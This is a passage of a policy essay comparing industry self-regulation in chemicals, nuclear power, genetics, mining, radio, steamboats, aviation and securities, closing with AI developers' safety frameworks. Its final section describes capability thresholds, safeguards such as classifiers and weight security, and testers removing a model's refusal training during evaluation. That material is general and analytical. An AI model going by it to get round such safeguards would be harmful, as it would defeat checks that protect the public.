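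Their method depends on firms joining as a whole, while pollution happens plant by plant. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates this with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do part of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing many such plants with similar ones outside the programme should isolate the effect of membership, as long as cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another.

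By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent non-member plants. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of progress. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, had found no difference on average and an increase only in some versions of the test. There is therefore stronger evidence that membership did not reduce pollution than that it raised pollution by this much.

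By contrast, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

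This is the best evidence in Responsible Care's favour, though some critics cite only the pollution studies. The two findings are compatible. An explosion wrecks the firm's own equipment, injures its own workers and quickly makes the news, whereas routine emissions spread beyond the site, cost the firm little and are hard to compare across firms without statistical analysis. If this difference explains the findings, the code worked where members bore much of the harm themselves.

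### What outside auditors changed

In 2002 The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported a response to Lenox's research from Yosie, a spokesman for Responsible Care. He said that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. He also said that the World Summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative, but none of these points addressed members' emissions.

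The association later required every member to get outside certification. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the scheme, which started in 2005. Members had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Independent auditors visited a firm's headquarters and some of its plants. They checked that it had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them, but the standard did not require any particular level of environmental performance.

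The audits made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at members' plants with the change at other plants. They found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either.

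These results are awkward for King and Lenox, who had proposed that a code needs "informed outsiders" to enforce it. King was still optimistic in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he reports that a federal document credited their research with helping Responsible Care to achieve its promise. But their proposal had called for sanctions as well as outsiders, and the outsiders who arrived knew mainly about management systems. (Auditors of AI companies face the same choice between checking a firm's procedures and checking what it makes.) The audits also had less left to improve, because by 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original programme, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

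### Nuclear power: hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, because meeting government rules would not guarantee safety. In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly in the hope of avoiding stricter regulation. INPO's founding chairman said of companies with reactor licences that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his book, the standard history, from that remark.

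INPO is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Its board is mostly utility executives, but its first chief executive, the retired admiral Eugene Wilkinson, came from outside the business. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* records that he had served under Hyman Rickover in the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes appalling safety practices in the industry before the accident. Many utilities had run their reactors much as they ran coal plants.

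INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). All 22 companies licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States are members. A team visits each plant about every two years. It includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like and take ideas back to their own companies. The team compares the plant with INPO's standards in 15 areas, briefs the utility's chief executive before leaving, and gives the plant an overall numerical rating. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored performance data between visits, with one person responsible for about six plants, which shortens the detection lag in the self-enforcement inequality.

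A bad rating has consequences well before anyone gets hurt. INPO's president has announced the best and worst performers at an annual meeting of chief executives, who have the power to act on the results. The meeting still takes place, and in November 2025 the chair of the federal regulator joined INPO's head on stage there, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' collective insurer. The results affect what each member pays, so a careless utility pays more every year even if it never has an accident.

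If a member will not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive goes to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the member. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs this up with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO tells a utility when something is reportable to the commission, and if the utility does not report it, INPO makes sure the commission finds out. King and Lenox say that INPO has twice shared its own assessment of a member with the commission, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

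At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the two kinds of pressure were closely combined. Rees describes how INPO successfully pushed for the plant's managers to be replaced. But the commission had already closed the plant in 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. With the plant closed and no date for reopening it, the utility had good reason to listen to INPO.

### What Rees's evidence cannot separate

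Rees conducted well over 100 interviews and used INPO documents he obtained through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility subject to the freedom of information law. He makes a persuasive case that INPO changed how utilities managed their reactors. In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended INPO as a model for offshore drilling.

Still, researchers can't measure INPO's effect by comparing members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care, because every nuclear utility joined at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general difficulty with codes in concentrated industries. Safety may also have improved because the regulator changed its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the weaker plants. Interviews can show that managers feared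 a bad rating, but not how many accidents that fear prevented or how much of it was really fear of the regulator.

INPO reports that the median plant is available to produce more than 93 per cent of its possible output, and that workers' radiation doses are near their lowest ever. It also admits that its aim of halving the number of serious equipment and operating failures from the 2021 level is "proving to be challenging". The system has also missed large problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the commission could have prevented the damage by following their existing procedures.

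Outsiders can't check much of this, because INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. INPO argues that staff speak frankly only when they know their words will stay inside the industry. A group founded by Ralph Nader fought for nine years to obtain INPO reports that the commission held, and lost in 1993. A panel of utility leaders also sought more openness in 1985, when it recommended naming the plants that did best and worst. That was the only one of the panel's recommendations that the industry rejected.

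### The geneticists' pause

Molecular biologists raised safety concerns before any accident had happened. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

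In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that the more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory should be and the weaker the bacterium, so that it would die if it escaped. They also agreed to put off a few experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most American biomedical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. The guidelines applied to every institution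 that took NIH money for such work, and each had to set up a biosafety committee to review experiments.

Scientists gave up little by observing the pause. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. Most of them depended on the same few funders, and in Britain the Medical Research Council also told its own scientists to stop. A biologist who broke the pause would have had to publish a discovery to get credit for it, and publishing would have revealed the violation. Above all, the scientists were only postponing their experiments, and their rivals were waiting too.

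Little money was at stake yet, but some people expected that to change. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause.

Critics of the Asilomar meeting object mainly that its organisers limited it to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Nearly everyone who took part in the decisions was a scientist, and most had an interest in resuming their research. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers reply that a four-day meeting could settle a technical question but would have settled nothing if it had also taken on weapons and ethics. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why so few people from outside the field had a say in how much risk was acceptable. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments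 at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed them.

The dangers turned out to be much smaller than Berg's group had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978. So although the geneticists kept to the pause, their success is weak evidence that the precautions would have contained something really dangerous.

### Who checked, and what a breach cost

| Code | Who checked | What a breach cost | Threat from the state |
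|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1989–2004 | Mostly the firm itself | Embarrassment, and expulsion in theory | Stricter law for the whole industry |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Outside auditors of management systems | Trouble keeping a certificate | Rules already covered most of the original code |
| INPO | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Shame before other chief executives, dearer insurance, suspension | A regulator that could close one plant |
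| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Local biosafety committees and the NIH | Loss of research grants | The funder could act by itself, and Congress was considering bills |

The threat of law was real in all three fields, but in chemicals it applied to the industry as a whole. A new statute would bind clean and dirty firms alike, so a single firm could not escape it by behaving well or bring it on by being slightly worse than average. That left each firm with a reason to free ride. Nuclear operators and scientists lacked that reason because the government could punish an offender individually. The nuclear regulator could shut Peach Bottom and leave other plants running. The NIH could withdraw one scientist's grant, as it did after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used the new techniques on two patients abroad in 1980 without the approval he needed.

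Three cases can't show that this was decisive, because INPO's members and the geneticists also had little to gain by getting ahead of each other. As King and Lenox note, government regulation had reduced competition between nuclear utilities, and one utility could hardly take another's customers by skimping on maintenance.

The geneticists lost that advantage within a few years. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, which could bring a scientific prize and a profitable drug. The team used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. It said it destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public did not learn of the unapproved work until September. By then Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter and worked at the same university, had co-founded Genentech to make drugs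 with the new methods. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, some of which would have covered private firms, but none passed.

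## What made private rules give way to the state?

None of the recombinant-DNA bills passed, so the geneticists kept their guidelines without a statute. Most of the other groups in this history eventually came under a statute, sometimes because their own rules had failed. But the gold miners' codes became law because they worked, and the aircraft makers of the 1920s asked the federal government to regulate them.

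### Miners' customs become law

California had to back the miners' codes indirectly in 1851, because Congress had admitted the state on condition that it never interfere with the disposal of federal land. Stephen Field, a lawyer in the legislature, therefore wrote the clause on local customs as a rule of evidence. The clause governed how courts settled disputes over land but did not grant land to anyone.

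McCurdy's *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California, 1850-1866* describes how judges then reshaped the customs. Field joined the state's Supreme Court in 1857, and the court soon decided that his clause determined only what evidence it would hear. One district required miners to work their claims two days in every ten, and a newcomer took over a claim whose holder had gone to buy a pump for his flooded shaft. In 1858 the court ruled that fetching machinery could count as work. Three years later it upheld a purchaser's right to a tract of 1,500 by 2,800 feet, equal to 6,720 claims in a district that allowed each man 625 square feet. It held that the limit applied to ground a man had staked, not to ground he had bought. Miners had written such limits to keep a few people from taking the diggings, but after this ruling anyone with enough money could buy more than the limit.

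The court also limited the power of the miners' meetings. Newcomers could still vote to reduce the enormous claims of the first two or three arrivals, but not ordinary-sized claims that other men already held.

A miner's claim was now good against everybody except the owner of the land, the United States. California's judges had warned that federal forbearance "confers no positive right upon the miner", a passage the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted. The warning began to matter in the 1860s, when some members of Congress wanted to auction the mineral lands. Miners' groups and western legislatures petitioned against the idea, and Senator William Stewart of Nevada drafted an alternative. According to *Legal Aspects of Mineral Resources Exploitation*, he argued that secure titles would attract investment and produce more gold, which would raise the value of federal land and so reduce the national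 debt. His logic "escapes one from time to time", according to the same account, but the Senate passed the bill.

In July 1866 the U.S. Congress opened the mineral lands to exploration, subject to the miners' local rules. A miner who had worked a vein under those rules and put $1,000 of labour and improvements into it could post a map of it, wait ninety days for objections, and buy it for $5 an acre.

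He received a patent, a federal deed that ended both the risk that the government would sell the mine to somebody else and the duty to keep working it. He could leave the mine idle, mortgage it, or sell it to investors who would never have trusted a camp recorder's book. The 1866 act offered patents only for veins in rock. Congress did not extend them to placer ground, the loose gravel where most of California's early miners had worked, until 1870. This weakens Umbeck's inference, from the tiny number of patents in the first year, that miners were content with the rights they had.

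In 1872 Congress filled in the details with *An Act to promote the Development of the mining Resources*. Districts could still make rules, but only within federal limits. A new claim could run up to 1,500 feet along a vein. The miner had to mark its boundaries on the ground and do at least $100 of work on it every year until he had a patent. Clay and Wright conclude that the federal laws largely confirmed the free mining that already existed and ended any hope of large public revenue from gold.

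Congress also copied the exclusions. Only citizens and people who had declared their intention to become citizens could claim mineral land. Chinese immigrants could not naturalise, so the federal law excluded almost the same people as Columbia's code had.

### Farms under gravel

The miners' rules did not protect the farmers downstream. From the 1850s, mining companies used jets of water to wash hillsides through sluices and let the waste run into the nearest stream. By 1884, one eight-inch nozzle at the North Bloomfield mine, above the Yuba River, discharged 185,000 cubic feet of water an hour.

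Edwards Woodruff, who owned farmland and a block of stores in the valley, sued the companies. The federal circuit court for California described the damage in *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co.* (1884). Gravel had buried more than 15,000 acres along the Yuba, including all but 75 of the 1,275 acres owned by a local doctor named Teegarden. It had filled the river's channel in the valley to a depth of 25 feet or more, raising the riverbed above the surrounding land. Marysville started building levees in about 1868 and had to raise them every year. In 1875 one broke, and the town flooded for the first time. Residents paid 2 to 7 per cent of their property's assessed value in tax each year, much of it for levees. The companies had washed out about 100 million cubic yards of gravel, and 700 million remained.

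The companies replied that miners' customs allowed them to dump waste in the rivers, and that California and Congress had both recognised those customs. Judge Lorenzo Sawyer rejected this argument. He held that the statutes recognised customs only for settling miners' rights among themselves, on public land, within their own diggings, and that a custom letting miners bury private farms would break state law and the federal constitution. He ordered the companies to stop dumping permanently, but allowed them to return to court if anyone found a safe way to hold back the waste.

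No mining district code could have done the same. The farmers lived up to fifty miles outside the districts and had no vote at a miners' meeting. Even a district that sympathised with them had little reason to act alone. If fifty districts had each sent down an equal share of the gravel, a district that stopped would have spared the farmers only 2 per cent of it and put its own members out of work.

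A farmer could not easily punish the miners himself, either. The circuit court noted that he would have had to sue every miner separately for damages. Gravel from hundreds of mines mixed on its way downstream, so he could not trace any particular harm to one mine and would have won only token sums. Among whalers, by contrast, the victim of a breach usually knew which ship to blame.

The companies did make some effort to limit the damage. Miners built an eight-mile levee for $86,000, and the defendants in Woodruff's case paid 80 per cent of the cost. It broke in three places in June 1883, when a dam gave way upstream. An army engineer had also suggested buying lowland in the valley and diverting the whole river into it so the waste could settle there, but this seemed too expensive. If the industry could not afford somewhere to put its waste, part of its profit came at the expense of the people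 whose land it damaged.

The farmers waited twenty-two years for the injunction after the great flood of 1862 spread debris over a good deal of the Yuba's bottom land. Judge Matthew Deady, who agreed with Sawyer, explained that the burden had grown gradually, in a region where once the "individual will of the miner was the only law".

Legal Planet's *The First Federal Environmental Law Decision* (2011) says the ruling in effect shut down an industry. The North Bloomfield company kept discharging waste in 1884, and the court fined it $1,500 for contempt. In 1893, Congress outlawed hydraulic mining that harmed navigable rivers and created a commission to regulate the rest, as the appeals court recounts in *North Bloomfield Gravel Min. Co. v. United States* (1898).

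Defenders of private ordering can fairly point out that the plaintiff in 1884 was a private landowner who relied on the old common-law rule against using one's property to injure a neighbour's. Although he did not need a regulator, he needed a judge who could bind people who had made no agreement with him, which no miners' meeting could do.

### Crowded airwaves

Radio stations harmed each other by interfering with each other's signals, which should have made their problem easier to solve. A 1912 law required anyone with a transmitter to get a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, but in 1923 a court held that he could not refuse one to a qualified applicant. The secretary, Herbert Hoover, kept assigning wavelengths and hours anyway. This system relied largely on consent, and most broadcasters went along with it because they all wanted listeners to hear them.

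In December 1925 Zenith, a Chicago radio manufacturer, stopped consenting to the terms of its licence, which gave it two hours a week, on Thursday nights. It moved without permission to a wavelength that Hoover had left for Canadian stations. The government prosecuted and lost. On 16 April 1926, in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, a federal judge in Illinois found nothing in the 1912 law that let the secretary impose such conditions. The Justice Department came to the same view that summer. According to the Federal Judicial Center, broadcasters could then ignore whatever their licences said about frequency, power and hours.

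Hoover asked the stations to regulate themselves. Instead, almost 200 new stations went on the air in about seven months, and many older ones changed frequency or raised their power. Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927, ten months after the ruling. The Act gave a new Federal Radio Commission the power to grant or refuse temporary licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

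The usual conclusion is that radio proved self-regulation could not work. Justice Felix Frankfurter gave the classic version in a 1943 Supreme Court opinion, writing that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard". On this view, a frequency is like the gravel bar where men keep arriving until nobody gains by being there.

The economist Ronald Coase disagreed in a 1959 article on the federal regulator, arguing that the confusion came from a lack of property rights. If nobody owned land, one man might plant a crop, a second build a house on it, and a third turn it into a car park, but few people would conclude that a commission should choose who farms. He thought the government could instead define rights to frequencies, let people buy and sell them, and leave the courts to deal with trespassers.

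Thomas Hazlett, another economist, took the argument further in 1990 and returned to it in *Oak Leaves and the origins of the 1927 Radio Act* (Hazlett, 1998). He contends that a property rule was already forming. Before 1926, Hoover's department had generally protected whoever used a frequency first, and buyers paid for stations partly to get their frequencies. On Hazlett's account, the chaos began when the government stopped protecting first users, and leading broadcasters and politicians both preferred a licensing system they could influence.

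The best evidence for this reading is a case from Illinois. The Chicago Tribune's station broadcast at 302.8 metres. In September 1926 a rival moved to within 50 kilocycles of it, according to Quimbee's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, and the Tribune asked a state court to stop the interference. It argued that it had used the wavelength first, had spent money on its station, and had taught the public where to find it. In November the judge agreed that being first gave the Tribune a right worth protecting. He compared the case to western water law, which gives the first person to use a stream the better right to it. That doctrine came from the mining camps, and the mining act of 1866 had preserved it, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Jennison v. Kirk* (1878).

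Three weeks later Congress required every licensee to sign away any claim to own a wavelength. The timing suggests that legislators took such claims seriously. Courts soon ruled them out. In *City of New York v. Federal Radio Commission*, the judges rejected a city station's argument that the commission had taken its property by making it share its hours with a competitor.

Hazlett and Coase argue persuasively that the crowding of 1926 does not prove a commission was the only remedy. It is less clear that the courts could have resolved the interference in time. Oak Leaves was a preliminary ruling by one county judge, who could not bind a station in another state whose signal reached Chicago after dark. With more than 700 stations on the air, each pair that interfered might have needed its own lawsuit. Congress could have addressed this by writing the first user's right into federal law, as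 it had done for miners. Even on Hazlett's reading, the choice was between two kinds of state action, because the Tribune needed an injunction to enforce its right.

### Exploding boilers

Steamboat owners had no common safety code for the state to adopt. A boiler explosion on the *Washington* killed several people on the Ohio River in 1816, and the federal Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions and more than 2,500 deaths by 1848. Owners had some reason to be careful, because they lost their boats when boilers burst. But a boat on the western rivers lasted only about five years anyway, and a captain who ran his boilers hard could reach the passengers at the next landing before a rival did.

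For years nobody was sure why boilers exploded. The Franklin Institute, a society of engineers and manufacturers in Philadelphia, ran experiments in the 1830s with money from the federal Treasury. It found mostly ordinary causes, such as excessive pressure, bad iron and too little water. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed well over a hundred people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July.

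The 1838 law required boilers to be inspected every six months, but it did not define a sound boiler or say how to test one. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and shipowners paid them a fee for each visit. Owners had to employ "experienced and skilful" engineers, though nobody licensed or examined engineers. The law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, which helped injured people in court but did little to find bad boilers before they exploded.

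After another run of disastrous explosions, Congress replaced the system in August 1852. Inspectors now had to test every boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch for most boats. It required makers to stamp their iron plates so that inspectors could trace bad metal to its source, and it set up local boards to grant and revoke licences for engineers and pilots. Nine supervising inspectors met every year to compare results and revise the rules.

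Fewer people died in explosions over the next several years, but the law covered only passenger boats, and some people still took risks despite inspection. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, with a hastily patched boiler and about six times its permitted load, exploded near Memphis and killed well over a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers on their way home.

Boilers on land followed a different path. After an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote its own boiler rules. Manufacturers then faced the prospect of a different standard in every state, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a professional body, published a uniform code in 1915. States and cities later adopted the code as law, making it compulsory for owners who would never have followed it voluntarily.

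### An industry that asked for regulation

Aircraft makers wanted a federal law for much the same reason chemical companies later wanted Responsible Care. After the First World War, anyone could buy a surplus army trainer for a few hundred dollars and sell rides from a field. When a barnstormer crashed, the newspapers blamed flying in general, and passengers, banks and insurers stayed away from careful companies too.

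A trade association could not fix this, because a barnstormer had no reason to join. Private certification had the same limit. Underwriters' Laboratories, a testing company that insurers sponsored, began to register aircraft and pilots in the early 1920s, but a pilot without insurance did not need its approval.

Aircraft manufacturers, and companies that hoped to carry the mail, lobbied for compulsory rules. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's own history, industry leaders believed flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, about seven years after the flood of surplus aircraft. Under the act, the Commerce Department would license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents, set traffic rules and build lighted airways at public expense.

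Companies can want regulation for worse reasons than safety, such as keeping out competitors. Established airlines had asked for the safety rules of 1926, which kept out pilots who could not fly properly. They also asked for a second law, passed in 1938, that gave a federal board control of routes and fares. Over the next forty years, the board did not admit a single new trunk airline, meaning one that could compete on the main long-distance routes.

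### How brokers got a government behind them

Wall Street combined private and public rules more thoroughly than any of these industries. In May 1792 twenty-four New York brokers agreed to prefer one another in business and to charge customers a commission of at least a quarter of one per cent. The New York Stock Exchange grew out of that agreement. Its members traded large sums on their word alone, and a member who cheated another could lose his seat. Customers had much less protection. In the 1920s groups of traders could bid up a share among themselves, draw in the public and sell at the top, and the exchange seldom interfered.

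The crash of 1929 and the Senate hearings that followed led to the Securities Exchange Act of June 1934. Congress left the exchanges in place but made them register with a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and discipline their own members. Richard Whitney, the New York exchange's president, fought the bill and called the exchange a perfect institution. In March 1938 the public learned that he had been stealing from customers and from the exchange's fund for members' widows and orphans. Some leading financiers had known he was in trouble and kept quiet, which shows that a close-knit group can also use what it knows to protect an offender.

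The 1934 act did little to regulate the over-the-counter market, where thousands of dealers traded by telephone. The Maloney Act of June 1938 allowed these dealers to form a self-regulatory organisation under the SEC's supervision, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door.

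Congress turned this club into something close to a public authority in stages:

- The Maloney Act gave dealers a financial reason to join. Members could refuse to give non-members the discounts that dealers gave each other, and the act protected them from the antitrust suit that such a boycott would normally bring. The chemical industry's association lacked that protection.
- From 1975 the SEC had to approve almost every change to the association's rules and could change them itself. In the same year it ended the brokers' fixed commissions, 183 years after they had agreed on the first one.
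- In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for almost every firm that dealt in securities with the public off the exchanges. Dealers who disliked the association could no longer stay outside it under direct SEC supervision.
- In 2007 NASD merged with the part of the New York exchange that policed member firms. The result was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation, funded by its members' fees, that oversees more than 3,000 firms. It examines brokers before they can sell securities, inspects firms, and can demand documents and testimony from any member. When it accuses someone of breaking a rule, a panel hears the case, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel violators. The loser can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

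A federal appeals court held in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue people to collect its fines. It can only shut them out until they pay. Ranchers and cotton merchants also used exclusion to enforce their rules, but the law has made it far stronger for FINRA, because a broker it expels cannot simply carry on in business without it.

NASD's record has serious lapses. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the market that NASD owned, almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices to at least a quarter. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again lost $250 to a gap of a quarter, against $125 to a gap of an eighth. Dealers harassed others who broke the convention, so private enforcement worked, but at customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to police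 the dealers. NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better oversight and moved regulation into a separate subsidiary.

Self-regulation has also missed fraud by respected insiders. Bernard Madoff had chaired Nasdaq and sat on NASD's board. NASD and then FINRA examined his brokerage for years without finding the largest Ponzi scheme in history, which came to light in December 2008. FINRA said he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside its jurisdiction, but its own review found that it had missed opportunities to detect both his fraud and that of the Texas financier Allen Stanford. The SEC also failed to catch Madoff, despite repeated and detailed complaints, so the case does not show that a purely public regulator would have caught him.

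Judges have begun to ask how much power a private body may hold. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the expulsion. The judges reasoned that Congress probably could not let a private organisation put a company out of business without government review.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, concludes from finance that self-regulatory bodies could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Accountants lost more of their independence than brokers did. In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress replaced peer review among the auditors of listed companies with inspection by a new board. The board's standards need the SEC's approval. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use that board as their model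 for overseeing the auditors of AI companies.

### Replaced, copied or enforced?

| Field | Problem | Law or ruling | Interval | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold claims | Crowded diggings, 1849 | 1851 and 1866 | 2 and 17 years | Copied the miners' rules and enforced them |
| Mining debris | Farms buried, 1862 | 1884 | 22 years | Overrode a custom the companies claimed |
| Steamboats | Deadly explosion, 1816 | 1838 and 1852 | 22 and 36 years | Wrote rules where owners had none in common |
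| Radio | Zenith ruling, April 1926 | February 1927 | 10 months | Replaced a consensual system with licences |
| Aviation | Surplus aircraft, 1919 | 1926 | 7 years | Made compulsory what the industry wanted |
| Stockbroking | Crash of 1929 | 1934 and 1938 | 5 and 9 years | Put its force behind private bodies |

The state seldom discarded a private code that worked. Where people had settled who owned what, judges and legislators mostly adopted their rules and enforced them. Radio was the exception, because Congress abolished a property rule just as a court was beginning to recognise it. There were few conduct rules protecting outsiders for the state to copy, because the groups concerned had rarely written any. Sawyer had no miners' rule on debris to enforce, and the Congress of 1852 had no steamboat owners' rule on boiler pressure to adopt.

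When the state backed private rules, it also changed them. California's judges let buyers assemble thousands of claims, Congress turned the camps' prejudice against Chinese miners into a federal condition, and NASD's members gained an exemption from antitrust law in return for supervision. Nuclear operators kept more independence because a regulator backs INPO, but no statute forces utilities to join.

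These intervals should worry anyone who expects prompt legislation when outsiders are in danger. Broadcasters and aircraft makers, who wanted a law to protect their businesses, waited between ten months and seven years. Farmers on the Yuba and steamboat passengers waited more than two decades. Part of the difference arose because the federal government of the 1830s had few inspectors and doubted its authority to appoint more. The crash of 1929 brought a law within five years, but it had hurt a very large number of voters at once. The farmers' losses grew gradually as gravel built up a few inches at a time, and the companies responsible were among the richest in the state.

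## What have AI companies promised, and who can enforce it?

Unlike the hydraulic miners and the steamboat owners, AI companies have already written rules for their own conduct that are meant to protect outsiders. Most large developers have their own safety frameworks, and groups of companies have signed shorter joint statements, usually at a government's invitation.

### What a safety framework contains

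A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Under all three, if a model reaches a dangerous capability level, the company must have the required safeguards in place before it releases the model, and in some cases before it trains a stronger one.

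A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that a model could have, often the ability to help a person do harm. A typical threshold is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Companies also set thresholds for hacking and for AI research. They include AI research because a model that could do most of a laboratory's research might speed up progress so much that no one could check it.

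A company can't test a weapons threshold directly, since that would mean helping people to build weapons. It uses substitutes, such as virology exams, planning exercises and practice networks for the model to break into. To get the best performance they can, testers may undo the model's training to refuse and give it extra tools, because users may find ways to do the same after release. A low score lets the company rule out the danger for now, but a high score is harder to interpret, because writing a plan to grow a virus is much easier than growing one.

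A model that reaches the threshold needs two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from it. Security safeguards protect its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group recommends whether to accept the safeguards as good enough, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can review the decision.

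### One threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had to apply that threshold to Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025.

In one test, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4, those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who could also use the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent. Each average had a margin of error of 13 points. Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

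That was enough to trigger the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation as it happens and block help with such weapons. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers holding the weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them. Under the policy, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", who is also an Anthropic employee, made the decision and did not need approval from anyone outside the company.

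The case supports the defenders of voluntary codes, because Anthropic took on burdens that no law required. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block a biologist's legitimate question. But eight days before the release, when it would have to meet a stricter security standard, the company changed its policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It may have had good reasons, since few organisations can stop a trusted employee who is determined to steal.

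Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety policy after consulting a trust that elects some of the company's directors. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Rivals, customers and officials have no vote on this or any other AI company's policy, whereas miners had to win a vote among their neighbours to change a code.

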